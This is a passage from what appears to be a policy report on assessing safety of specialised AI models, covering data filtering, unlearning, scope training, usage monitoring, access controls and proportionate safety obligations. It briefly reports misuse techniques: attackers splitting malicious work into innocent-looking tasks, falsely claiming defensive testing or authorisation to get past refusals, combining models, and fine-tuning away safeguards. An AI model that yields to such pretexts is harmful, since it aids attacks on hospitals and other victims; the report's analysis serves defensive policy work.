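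A single before-and-after comparison may also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a project of Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests, and trying the settings users can choose. An outside assessor usually can't repeat the training, but can ask whether the developer did.

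### Filtering the training data

A developer that wants a narrow model can filter some knowledge out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology. Their filter first searched every training document for terms linked to dangerous biology. Documents with at least two such terms went to a small AI classifier, which decided whether to remove them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all of these documents, which made up between 8% and 9% of the training data.

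They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test, where the model rates each answer separately, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests unrelated to biology. The filtering also withstood deliberate attempts to teach the missing material, through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text. That is more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood, although O'Brien and colleagues note that it is not a very large amount in absolute terms. Someone trying to train the model further would probably have the most difficulty finding good enough material.

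Filtering has two limits. The models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool, so a coding agent with web access might regain some of what the filter removed. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. So filtering could plausibly produce a coding model that knows little about pathogens, but there is no reason to expect it to produce one that doesn't lie.

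The experiment used small models and multiple-choice questions, and developers can only filter data before they train a model. The experiment also removed only one small area of knowledge. A coding model needs some general knowledge to code well, so filtering suits a claim such as "this model cannot help with bioweapons" better than "this model can only code".

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which takes much less computation than training a new one. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains the model on ordinary text and on text about the unwanted subject at the same time. The training aims to keep the model's internal activity unchanged on the ordinary text and to make it as different as possible from before on the unwanted subject, so that the model can no longer use its knowledge of that subject.

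On ordinary tests, this method worked about as well as filtering, with similarly small effects on other abilities. Unlike filtering, it also made the model worse at using dangerous information even when it was given the answer. But further training on harmless, unrelated text soon undid the effect, and customers routinely do that kind of training when they adapt a model to their own work. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier methods of this type failed within a few hundred training steps at most.

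When a developer says it has "removed" an ability, an assessor should therefore ask how, and whether anyone measured the ability again after further training. Unlearning may be good enough if customers can't change the model, but if they can download or fine-tune it, the test result probably applies only to the original version. O'Brien and colleagues got the best overall protection by combining unlearning with filtering, though no combination withstood every attack they tried.

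### Training a model to stay on topic

A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to decline anything outside its field. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a study done at IBM, compares several ways of doing this. In one experiment, a small general model was supposed to accept only arithmetic word problems and simple program-execution tasks, which involve working out what a described function returns. Its training included examples of other requests to refuse, such as summarising an article. The test also included kinds of request that were not in the training, such as general questions.

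The table gives the average results. The last column shows how closely the model's answers to accepted tasks matched the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Accepted tasks it wrongly refused | Unfamiliar off-topic requests it refused | Quality on accepted tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A written instruction to stay on topic | 16% | 28% | 0.15 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of answers and refusals | 0% | 52% | 0.26 |
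| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 1% | 78% | 0.23 |
| Circuit breaking | 16% | 96% | 0.14 |
| A separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 4% | 93% | not measured |

Many products rely on a written instruction, the cheapest method, but it let through most of the off-topic requests. Fine-tuning improved the useful work but missed almost half of the unfamiliar requests. The classifier gave the best balance here, but it requires running an extra component. The results varied a lot between tasks, and the model is old and small, so a developer today might do much better. Yunis and colleagues also found that fine-tuning caught more off-topic requests when it used more varied examples of them, and that most methods needed few examples, sometimes only 128.

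When testers wrote prompts to get around the restrictions, circuit breaking worked better than the other methods. Fine-tuning had changed only how the model processed the end of a prompt, so some prompts could still bypass it.

Scope training is closer to a product restriction than a limit on ability, because the model still has the knowledge. It is useful to a company that runs the model itself and wants its coding assistant to answer fewer medical questions. It gives much less assurance once other people have the weights. It also does not help when a dangerous or medical request is itself a coding task, as with the dose calculator for a clinic.

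### When the narrow field is itself dangerous

For some models, a narrow purpose is a reason to test more. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences roughly as language models learn from text. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes one called Evo, which learned from the DNA of bacteria and other simple single-celled organisms. Genes with related functions tend to sit close together in these organisms, so if a researcher gives Evo a stretch of DNA, it can propose new genes with functions similar to those of the genes usually found near it. Such a model can't write an essay or a phishing email, and it would look extremely narrow on a general-knowledge test, but it could still be dangerous if the same skill extended to pathogens.

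The developers of its successor, Evo 2, dealt with this by making the model narrower within its own field. They trained it on about 9 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life, but left out viruses that can infect human cells. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at making predictions about them. It also made the model less useful to people who develop vaccines and treatments, because they need good predictions about those viruses too.

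How long such an exclusion lasts depends partly on who can retrain the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological AI, reports that fine-tuning has stripped safeguards from open-weight models and recovered hazardous information. It recommends several layers of protection, including monitoring and limits on access. It also recommends separate safeguards for agents that connect a language model to biological software or laboratory equipment.

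Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, according to a survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Another study it cites rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. About one in seven of the highest-performing tools therefore had high potential for misuse and was free for anyone to download. Some developers are more careful, such as Google DeepMind, which lets only selected researchers use its protein design model, AlphaProteo.

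## Checking how the model is used and who can use it

Most specialised models keep much of their general ability, so the safety of a "coding only" model depends heavily on who can use it and what they ask it to do. xAI gave no usage figures for Grok Code Fast 1, although a developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually produce such figures.

### Measuring use outside the stated purpose

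The developer first has to decide what counts as use outside the stated purpose. "Anything except coding" is too crude, because a request for a dose calculator is a coding task with medical consequences. A better method is to give each conversation two labels, one for the kind of work (such as coding or advice) and one for the subject (such as medicine or law).

Next, the developer draws a random sample of conversations from every sales channel and has a language model label them. People should check some of the labels by hand, because small errors matter a lot when outside use is rare. Suppose 2% of conversations really fall outside coding, and the classifier recognises 90% of those but also mislabels 3% of the coding conversations. It will then report about 4.7%, more than twice the true share. A developer that has measured both error rates can correct the figure:

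true share = (reported share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that is (4.7 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or about 2%.

Even with perfect labels, a sample of 10,000 conversations leaves a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the model handles a million conversations a day, between 17,000 and 23,000 of them are probably outside coding.

An assessor should ask for the number of conversations of a given kind as well as their share of the traffic. In *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations in its consumer app were for these purposes, which was more than 131,000 conversations in its sample of about 4.5 million. The number of users matters too. If most programmers ask a coding model one health question a month, health will be a tiny share of the traffic, but a dangerous fault in the model's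 health answers could reach most of its users.

### How coding tools came to do other work

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to label messages from OpenAI's consumer plans and found that only 4.2% concerned programming. The share will be far higher among people who choose a coding model, so the figure can't be used as an estimate for such a model. But it does show how often people ask about other things when a product accepts any question.

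Agents have spread beyond programming as well. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that software engineering made up only about half of agents' actions through its public API. Anthropic sells those models for general use, so the other uses did not depart from their stated purpose.

Claude Code is a closer case, because Anthropic launched it as a tool for programmers. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the company expected developers to use it for coding, and they did, but then they "quickly began using it for almost everything else". Anthropic gave no figures, but it responded by building Cowork, a version for people who don't program, which can sort a downloads folder or turn pictures of receipts into a spreadsheet.

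The software developer Willison (2026) had been calling Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool, because it can run commands on a computer and a user who knows how can do almost any computer task that way. Fortune reported that the product's name and its programmer's interface had put other people off. The coding label had therefore probably held back some general use, but only until Anthropic introduced Cowork, with a new name and interface. Anthropic extended Cowork from its most expensive individual plan to all paid plans within two weeks in January 2026, and released it on Windows in February.

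Claude Code runs on Anthropic's general models, so the new users did not get a model that the company had tested only for code. If it had run on a specialised model with fewer tests, the usage forecast for that model would have been out of date within weeks.

### Misuse that a sample will miss

A random sample of conversations can measure common behaviour but is nearly useless for finding rare crimes. If one conversation in a million helps with a serious attack, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including such a conversation. To find these cases, the developer has to screen all the traffic for a few specific dangers, look at what each account does over time, and follow up reports from victims and other companies.

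A count of use outside the stated purpose also misses criminals who use a coding model to write code. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 targets, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers split the work into tasks that looked innocent on their own, and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. A classifier that checked each request separately could have labelled much of this as ordinary programming.

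Some attackers use someone else's account, so the developer's records show an approved customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes misuse involving business customers' stolen credentials. The company finds this misuse hard to spot unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

These reports cover only the cases that a company found and chose to publish, so an assessor can't use them to calculate a rate of misuse. A developer that reports no severe misuse should explain how it searched for it.

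### Where the developer cannot look

How much a developer can see of a model's use depends on how people access it. In its own closed product, the developer can usually see whole sessions. Through an API, it may see only separate requests, without knowing what the customer's software does with the answers. In the 2026 study of agents, Anthropic had to analyse API actions one at a time because it could not reliably join them into sessions.

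Resellers make it harder to check how a model is used, because a partner that hosts the model may not share its traffic data. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) acknowledges that the company may have less direct visibility into the user, the setting or the purpose of a request when customers come through other platforms. The developer can still ask each reseller to run the same classifier and report the totals. Without those totals, a usage figure covers only direct customers, who may well differ from those who use resellers.

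Some business customers also insist on zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their conversations. The developer can classify requests as they arrive and store only the counts, but it can't reread a suspicious exchange later. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise in which cloud storage controlled by the customer holds the data needed to detect misuse. It planned to introduce this in stages from the autumn.

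A developer that releases a model's weights for download cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. Download counts indicate interest in the model but don't measure its use. The developer can survey users, look at public apps and modified versions, and collect incident reports, but people who misuse the model have strong reasons to avoid appearing in any of these sources. An estimate that few people use an open model outside its field is therefore mostly guesswork.

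### Controls that could do the work of a prescription

Patients can get a prescription drug only if a clinician approves it. No single control provides an equivalent check for AI, but a developer can combine several. How well each works depends on how people access the model.

| Control | Public API | Closed product | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified users | The developer can check its customers, but seldom their users | The developer can check every user | The developer can check who downloads the model, but not who gets a copy |
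| Contracts | Customers agree to limits and must pass them on | Users agree to terms that few of them read | A licence can set limits, but the developer rarely learns of a breach |
| One-task interface | Each customer decides whether to build one | The developer decides | Whoever runs the model decides |
| Topic filters | The developer can run them on every request | The developer can also fit them to the task | Users can remove them |
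| Monitoring | The developer sees requests, often without context | The developer sees whole sessions | The developer sees nothing |
| Withdrawal of access | The developer can cut off a customer or retire the model | The developer can cut off a user or close the product | Nobody can recall the copies |

A company that hosts an open model for others can apply most of these controls itself. The controls protect only its own customers, since anyone else can still download the weights.

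Knowing who a user is doesn't show what that person will do. For OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, a user submits a photo of a government ID, and according to Willison, the most capable tools require a further application. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to ask only a small subset of users for ID, those whose accounts it had flagged, as part of an appeals process.

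Topic filters vary widely in breadth. xAI's narrow filters for its coding model would not have blocked a question about a rash. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cybersecurity work on the company's generally available models. Approved professionals can apply for one of three tiers with fewer blocks.

A developer can quickly withdraw a model it hosts. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after their launch to comply with a US government directive. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. If people had already downloaded the weights, the directive could not have removed their copies.

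### Announced limits and enforced limits

A developer can announce a limit by saying what a model is for, but enforcing it requires something that stops, slows or exposes people who try to go further. OpenAI gives an example of enforcement in which a user asks GPT-5.5 for working code to exploit a known software flaw. If the user has an ordinary account, the system blocks the chat, or the model declines and offers defensive help instead. The model writes a demonstration of the attack if the user has a verified account in the cybersecurity programme.

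An assessor can test an enforced limit by opening an ordinary account, making requests outside the stated use and counting how many succeed. Each blocked request also leaves a record, so the developer can see how often people try to go outside that use. If the developer only announces a limit, an assessor can test only whether users obey it.

Enforcement has drawbacks. Filters also block legitimate work, and Anthropic was still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. Identity checks collect sensitive documents and may shut out people without the right papers or employer. OpenAI argued that it should not centrally decide "who gets to defend themselves", and wanted clear criteria and automated checks instead. These are good reasons to reserve strict controls for the more dangerous abilities, but they don't justify giving a developer credit for a limit it has chosen not to enforce.

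### Trusted access to a biology model

In April 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for biology and drug discovery, and limited it to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) states that an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting. The programme began with business customers in the United States and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

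OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes how an organisation gets access. A representative verifies the organisation and states its intended use. After OpenAI's review, an account owner or administrator accepts the terms and activates access. In a large company's workspace, administrators are supposed to leave the model off by default and switch it on for approved staff. Approved organisations may use it only for internal work, so they can't put it inside a product for their own customers. OpenAI does not offer it through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which rules out one way of getting access through a reseller.

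Access has two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and it has stricter monitoring. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes a newer model. An organisation in the Discovery tier needs another review to move to the Research tier.

OpenAI thus checks users before they start and monitors some of them more closely afterwards, whereas the early fentanyl programme concentrated on the initial checks. The arrangement still relies on each customer's administrators. According to the help page, a person with two roles in the workspace can get access through one even if the other is set to "off", so a careless setting could let in an employee nobody approved.

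GPT-Rosalind's intended purpose is as narrow as that of xAI's coding model, but OpenAI treated the specialisation as a reason for more control. It has done the same in cybersecurity. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that a specialised model released in August 2026 was also limited to approved users.

### Utah's pilot of a prescribing AI

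Utah's pilot with the company Nolla Health gives legal permission only for a narrow use. Since 5 October 2026, Nolla's AI has been able to issue first prescriptions for acne. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months of relief from specified state rules, but only for the services in its approved proposal.

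In Utah's acne pilot, an adult patient verifies their identity, answers questions and scans their face with a phone. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments (applied to the skin). It may treat mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that human clinicians handle any medicine that is not topical.

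Physician checks loosen in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) takes from Nolla's own announcement:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians must approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

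To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not to rule out rare ones. If 500 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 170, at the 95% confidence level. A monthly sample of 10% will also miss nine out of ten isolated mistakes, which is why it matters that every side effect is reviewed. But a patient whose rash the AI has mistaken for acne might report nothing for weeks. Permitting only low-risk creams limits the harm more than the sampling does.

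The legal terms give Nolla reasons to stay within its limits. It cannot use Utah's relief for other services, and all parties must agree in writing to any change to the proposal. Its terms of service also cannot disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's authorised outputs. A coding-model developer that puts "not medical advice" in its terms is seeking the protection that Utah denied Nolla.

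One weakness in the supervision is that Nolla itself submits the monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, although the agreement also lets it share data with state-vetted outside auditors. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, commenting on Utah's earlier pilot of AI prescription renewals, said the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts want AI systems that prescribe to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

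### What should trigger a reassessment

A usage figure is out of date as soon as the product or its customers change, so the developer and the assessor should agree in advance on what will prompt a new review. The first trigger is an amount of use outside the intended purpose, which should match the amount assumed in the developer's safety argument. If the developer assumes that no more than 1% of conversations, and no more than 10,000 a day, fall outside coding, exceeding either figure should lead to a review. Both limits are necessary. If the share stays at 0.8% while traffic grows from one million to five million conversations a day, outside use rises from 8,000 to 40,000 a day without exceeding the 1% limit.

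A new sales channel, consumer app, open chat box or reseller should trigger a review before launch, as should advertising aimed at another profession, because the old figures are weak evidence about the new customers. OpenAI takes this approach with GPT-Rosalind. Permission to use it in ChatGPT does not extend to the API, and permission for one model does not automatically cover the next. In Utah, Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hoped to treat patients from the age of 13 and saw promise in treating urinary infections and flu. Each of these additions would need a change to the proposal.

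One confirmed case of severe harm should prompt a new review, however small the share of use outside the model's intended field. So should a near miss that reveals a fault in the controls, such as a stolen account that went unnoticed for weeks. A new version of the model also needs a review, because it may be able to do more outside its field. The developer also needs a new review whenever it can see less of how the model is used. If a customer that accounts for a third of the traffic switches to zero data retention, the reported share of outside use may fall simply because the developer can no longer see what that customer does.

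The plan should also specify the person who must act, the deadline, and what happens in the meantime. A developer that hosts its model can pause a new channel or narrow the product while it investigates. It loses those options once it releases the weights, so it must settle the question first.

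## Deciding which safety obligations may be reduced

An assessor who has test results and usage figures for a specialised model must still decide which safety obligations they justify reducing. A lighter obligation saves the developer time and money but moves some risk onto users and other people. Researchers, regulators and companies disagree about how much the intended use should count in that decision.

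### The case for lighter duties

Safety engineers usually assess a product for the conditions in which it will be used. They assess self-driving vehicles, for example, for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). Work on frontier AI typically concerns questions that don't depend on any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control. A developer of a coding tool can fairly ask assessors to spend more of their effort on coding.

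Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to guarantee that the model never helps a phisher would be to make it refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

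This argument supports lighter safety obligations less than a developer might hope. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they consider their argument weaker for accidents. They also accept that studying the model makes sense when people might rely on flawed legal or medical advice. If safety depends on context, a developer that wants lighter obligations has to know the context, which requires usage data. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Cullen's position is more useful to an assessor, who has to decide case by case.

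A general test can also miss how a specialised product behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. It recommends testing models in every form that developers and their customers plan to use. A developer that spends its whole budget on chat tests may learn little about how its coding agent behaves. However, the paper recommends agent tests in addition to direct tests of the model, so it doesn't support dropping chat tests for a model that customers also use for chat.

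The burden of an obligation matters too. In EU law, the principle of proportionality requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) applies this principle to tests of general-purpose models. A test is suitable if it gives enough information about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what it reveals. Several of the paper's contributors work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

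Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to expensive ones only if the results give cause for concern. To find out whether a model could help a criminal exploit unknown software flaws, an evaluator could begin with HonestCyberEval, which points the model to the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that clearly fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If the model does well, the evaluator moves on to BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, and perhaps to CyberGym, which covers more flaws and costs more to run. A truly narrow model would need only the first test, so its developer would have a lighter burden without having to argue about intended use.

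Small developers have a stronger case for reduced obligations, because a fixed list of tests takes a larger share of their resources. Mougan and colleagues would weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity, but would also consider how far the provider caused its own constraints. They treat open-source release and a large number of potential users as early signs of risk, and both can apply to a company with ten employees. Such a company's size is a good reason to let it use cheaper tests or another company's results, but not to accept more injuries.

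### The case against

The developer writes the label and benefits from a narrow one. According to the Federal Register, the FDA relied partly on a 1976 House of Representatives report when it refused to consider only a maker's promotional claims. Under that report, the government may consider how people use a product when deciding whether it is a medical device. Developers can answer that outsiders can check an AI label too. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside parties to lead red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to put a model to harmful use. A developer that discovers its model is useful for hacking, and cannot prevent this, would have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it is better off not finding out.

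Much of the harm also falls on people who never chose the model. Someone who receives a phishing email gains nothing from the sender's cheap coding assistant. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their own approach, which relies on defences outside the model, places a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear part of it, but they saw no legal way to make them do so.

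A further objection is that people who want to misuse a model look for the one with the weakest safeguards. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that the cost of reliably getting past their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. It argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of misusers that used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

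A model doesn't have to be very capable to help an attacker. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed that an attacker can split a malicious task, giving the difficult but innocent parts to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker one. The two models together produced malicious scripts and vulnerable code much more often than either did alone.

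Evidence about which AI models criminals choose is mixed. SecurityBrief UK reports that users of criminal forums complain about the safeguards on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and are shifting towards open-weight models such as Qwen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen attackers use cheap open models or illegal resellers of API access. But an expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) says hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take technical expertise and computing resources to run.

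Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case in which someone illicitly copied a model's abilities, none of it involved the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. This is consistent with misusers avoiding strong safeguards, but Fable 5 only came out in June, so they had much less time to use it.

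Criminals seem to want a model that is easy to use and seldom refuses. A coding model with light safeguards, hosted by its developer, would offer both.

The usual reply is to ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this comparison, and Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model. If so, another mediocre coding model with weak safeguards adds little risk, but the reply doesn't work for a leading model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that two closed models in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since the institute began testing. The institute values the time before open models catch up, because defenders can use it to prepare.

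Rivals may also copy a label that saves money. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, has predicted that companies' AI will increasingly differ in whether it carries safety restrictions, according to thezvi in *AI #132 Part 2*. Light safeguards would then become a selling point. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to prepare tests for dangerous capabilities "prior to deploying frontier coding models". FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every frontier model, made up of defences that some developers already run. This would keep companies from competing on weaker safeguards but still let them skip tests irrelevant to their product.

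### A rule for each kind of harm

A developer can reduce an obligation by skipping a test, accepting a worse result than usual, or removing a safeguard. The evidence the developer needs to justify the reduction depends on whether the harm comes from the setting where the model is used, the model's abilities, or its tendencies.

| Source of harm | Skip the test if | Lower the threshold if | Remove the safeguard if |
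| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting, such as bad medical advice | The product can't take such requests, or usage data from every channel show that few people make them and that any injuries would be minor | The expected number of injuries stays small and users see a warning beside the answer | It disrupts the real work, and a trial without it shows no more harm |
| Ability, such as help with a cyberattack | The model clearly fails an easier test, with tools available and safeguards off | Anyone can already download a model that is at least as capable | The model lacks the ability, or only verified users can reach it |
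| Tendency, such as lying | Another test covers the same tendency in every form in which people use the model | The model can do little on its own, and someone reliably checks its work | Tests without it show that the tendency is gone, or the product no longer gives the model the power to do that harm |

For harms that arise from the setting where a model is deployed, usage figures are good evidence because injuries rise with the number of people exposed. They are not enough when a single bad answer could kill someone. Testing how a coding model replies to a suicidal user takes little effort, so a developer should do it even if such conversations are rare.

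Some safeguards interfere with a specialised model's intended use. For example, a coding assistant might show a crisis helpline whenever a user types "kill", which is also the standard command for stopping a program. The developer can reasonably remove that keyword filter after checking that the assistant still recognises people who need help without it.

For dangerous abilities, usage figures are very weak evidence of safety, because one capable misuser can be enough to cause serious harm. The developer has to show either that the model lacks the ability or that people who might misuse it can't get access. The developer can also argue that the model adds nothing to what misusers can already do, but the comparison should be with open-weight models, because nobody can recall their copies. If two companies each justified weak safeguards by pointing to the other's hosted model, neither would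 have to improve its safeguards.

The misuse of Claude Code showed that cyberattacks fall within a coding model's stated purpose, so that purpose is a reason for more safeguards against them. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, point out that coding agents have to refuse malicious requests even though the technical detail often hides the intent. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco researchers found examples of this in prompt histories that criminals had accidentally left online, including some from Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. When a model refused, the hackers often got their way by claiming authorisation. One of them used an AI tool to scan 9,180 computers and took credentials and source code from 54 systems.

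A tendency carries over to every task the model performs, so the intended use matters less than the power the product gives the model. If an editor plug-in wrongly describes a change it proposes, a programmer can read the change before accepting it, but an agent that runs commands overnight can do a lot of damage before anyone reads its report. The plug-in's developer could therefore accept a somewhat worse honesty score, provided that programmers do review the changes. Many people stop checking a tool that is usually right, so the assessor should also ask for evidence that this review happens.

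### Skipping a test and excusing a failure

Excusing a failed test takes stronger evidence than skipping an irrelevant one, because the developer already knows about a fault.

To decide whether a test is irrelevant, a developer can ask what it would do if the result were terrible. If it would do nothing, it can skip the test. For example, no chess score would change how a developer releases a coding model. But if a terrible score on medical questions would lead the developer to add a warning or delay the release, the test is relevant, and only its cost could justify skipping it. The developer should write down its answer before seeing any results.

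When a model misses a safety limit, the developer needs new evidence, beyond a prediction of how people will use the model, that the fault doesn't appear in the product or can't do much harm there. This evidence should come from a test that the model could also fail, and the developer should publish the result next to the limit the model missed. If the developer's safety framework contains no exception for the case, someone who isn't responsible for the launch date should decide whether to make one. xAI had none of this evidence when it excused Grok Code Fast 1's honesty result.

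Treating failures strictly creates an incentive not to test, as Narayanan and Kapoor's point about red teaming suggests. An assessor can reduce that incentive by expecting at least an inexpensive screening test for every serious risk, and by treating an unexplained gap in the results as seriously as a poor score.

Any reduction should also have an end date. Google DeepMind assumes in its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that if a model stays below an alert threshold, later models will too until the next regular round of tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask why such a conclusion should hold for that long. Some of the abilities that could make a model deceptive are also useful in a product, so the developer is working to strengthen them. A decision to skip an honesty test should therefore expire with each new version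 of the model.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a coding model has 2 million users, 5% of whom also use it for other things, and a general assistant has 50 million users. All the figures in this example are invented.

Of the coding model's 2 million users, 5%, or 100,000 people, are exposed to everyday errors outside coding. The assistant exposes 50 million people to such errors, 500 times as many. If bad medical advice hurts one in 10,000 exposed people each year, the coding model injures 10 people a year and the assistant 5,000. This difference is a good reason to spend far more on medical testing for the assistant.

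Fewer people ask the coding model about drugs, but each of them faces the same one-in-10,000 chance of injury as someone who asks the assistant. The calculation assumes that both models make harmful errors equally often. If the coding model made them 20 times as often because nobody had tested it, it would injure 200 people instead of 10, and the gap between the models would shrink from 500-fold to 25-fold.

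Severe misuse needs a different calculation, because even one case may be a disaster. If each user has a probability *p* of attempting it, and *n* users act independently, the chance of at least one attempt is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Let *p* be one in a million. For all 2 million users of the coding model, P is about 86%. For the 100,000 who use it for things other than coding, P is about 10%, and a developer might cite this lower figure to argue for weaker safeguards.

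That would be a mistake for cyberattacks, which usually count as coding. The right *n* is then 2 million. For other dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, 10% is still too low, because it assumes that misusers choose a model the way everyone else does. At one in a million, the general assistant has about 50 would-be misusers. If it refuses them and just 2% move to the less guarded coding model, that adds one person. When *m* is the expected number of people who arrive this way, the formula becomes approximately:

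P ≈ 1 − e^−(np + m)

| People counted | Expected misusers | Chance of at least one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 users who go beyond coding | 0.1 | 10% |
| The same, plus one who moves from the assistant | 1.1 | 67% |
| All 2 million users | 2 | 86% |
| The same, plus one who moves from the assistant | 3 | 95% |

One person in 50 is enough to raise the chance from 10% to 67%. These percentages are illustrative, because nobody knows the true rate of attempts or how many misusers would switch. But they show that a small customer base gives little protection if the safeguards are weak enough to attract misusers. Whether an attempt succeeds depends on what the model can do and on the safeguards that remain.

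### A coding model on a public interface

The next three products are also invented. In the example, the coding model's developer sells it through an API and several resellers. The developer made the model by fine-tuning its general assistant on code, and the model's biology scores are nearly as good as the assistant's. The developer asks to skip its tests for political bias, medical advice and biological weapons, to ignore a poor honesty score in chat, and to remove its filters for weapons questions.

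The developer may skip the political-bias test. It may also shorten the medical tests to a screening set, as long as that set covers overdoses and suicidal users, because a group of 100,000 users will probably include some people at risk. If the model does badly on the screening set, the developer must run the full medical tests.

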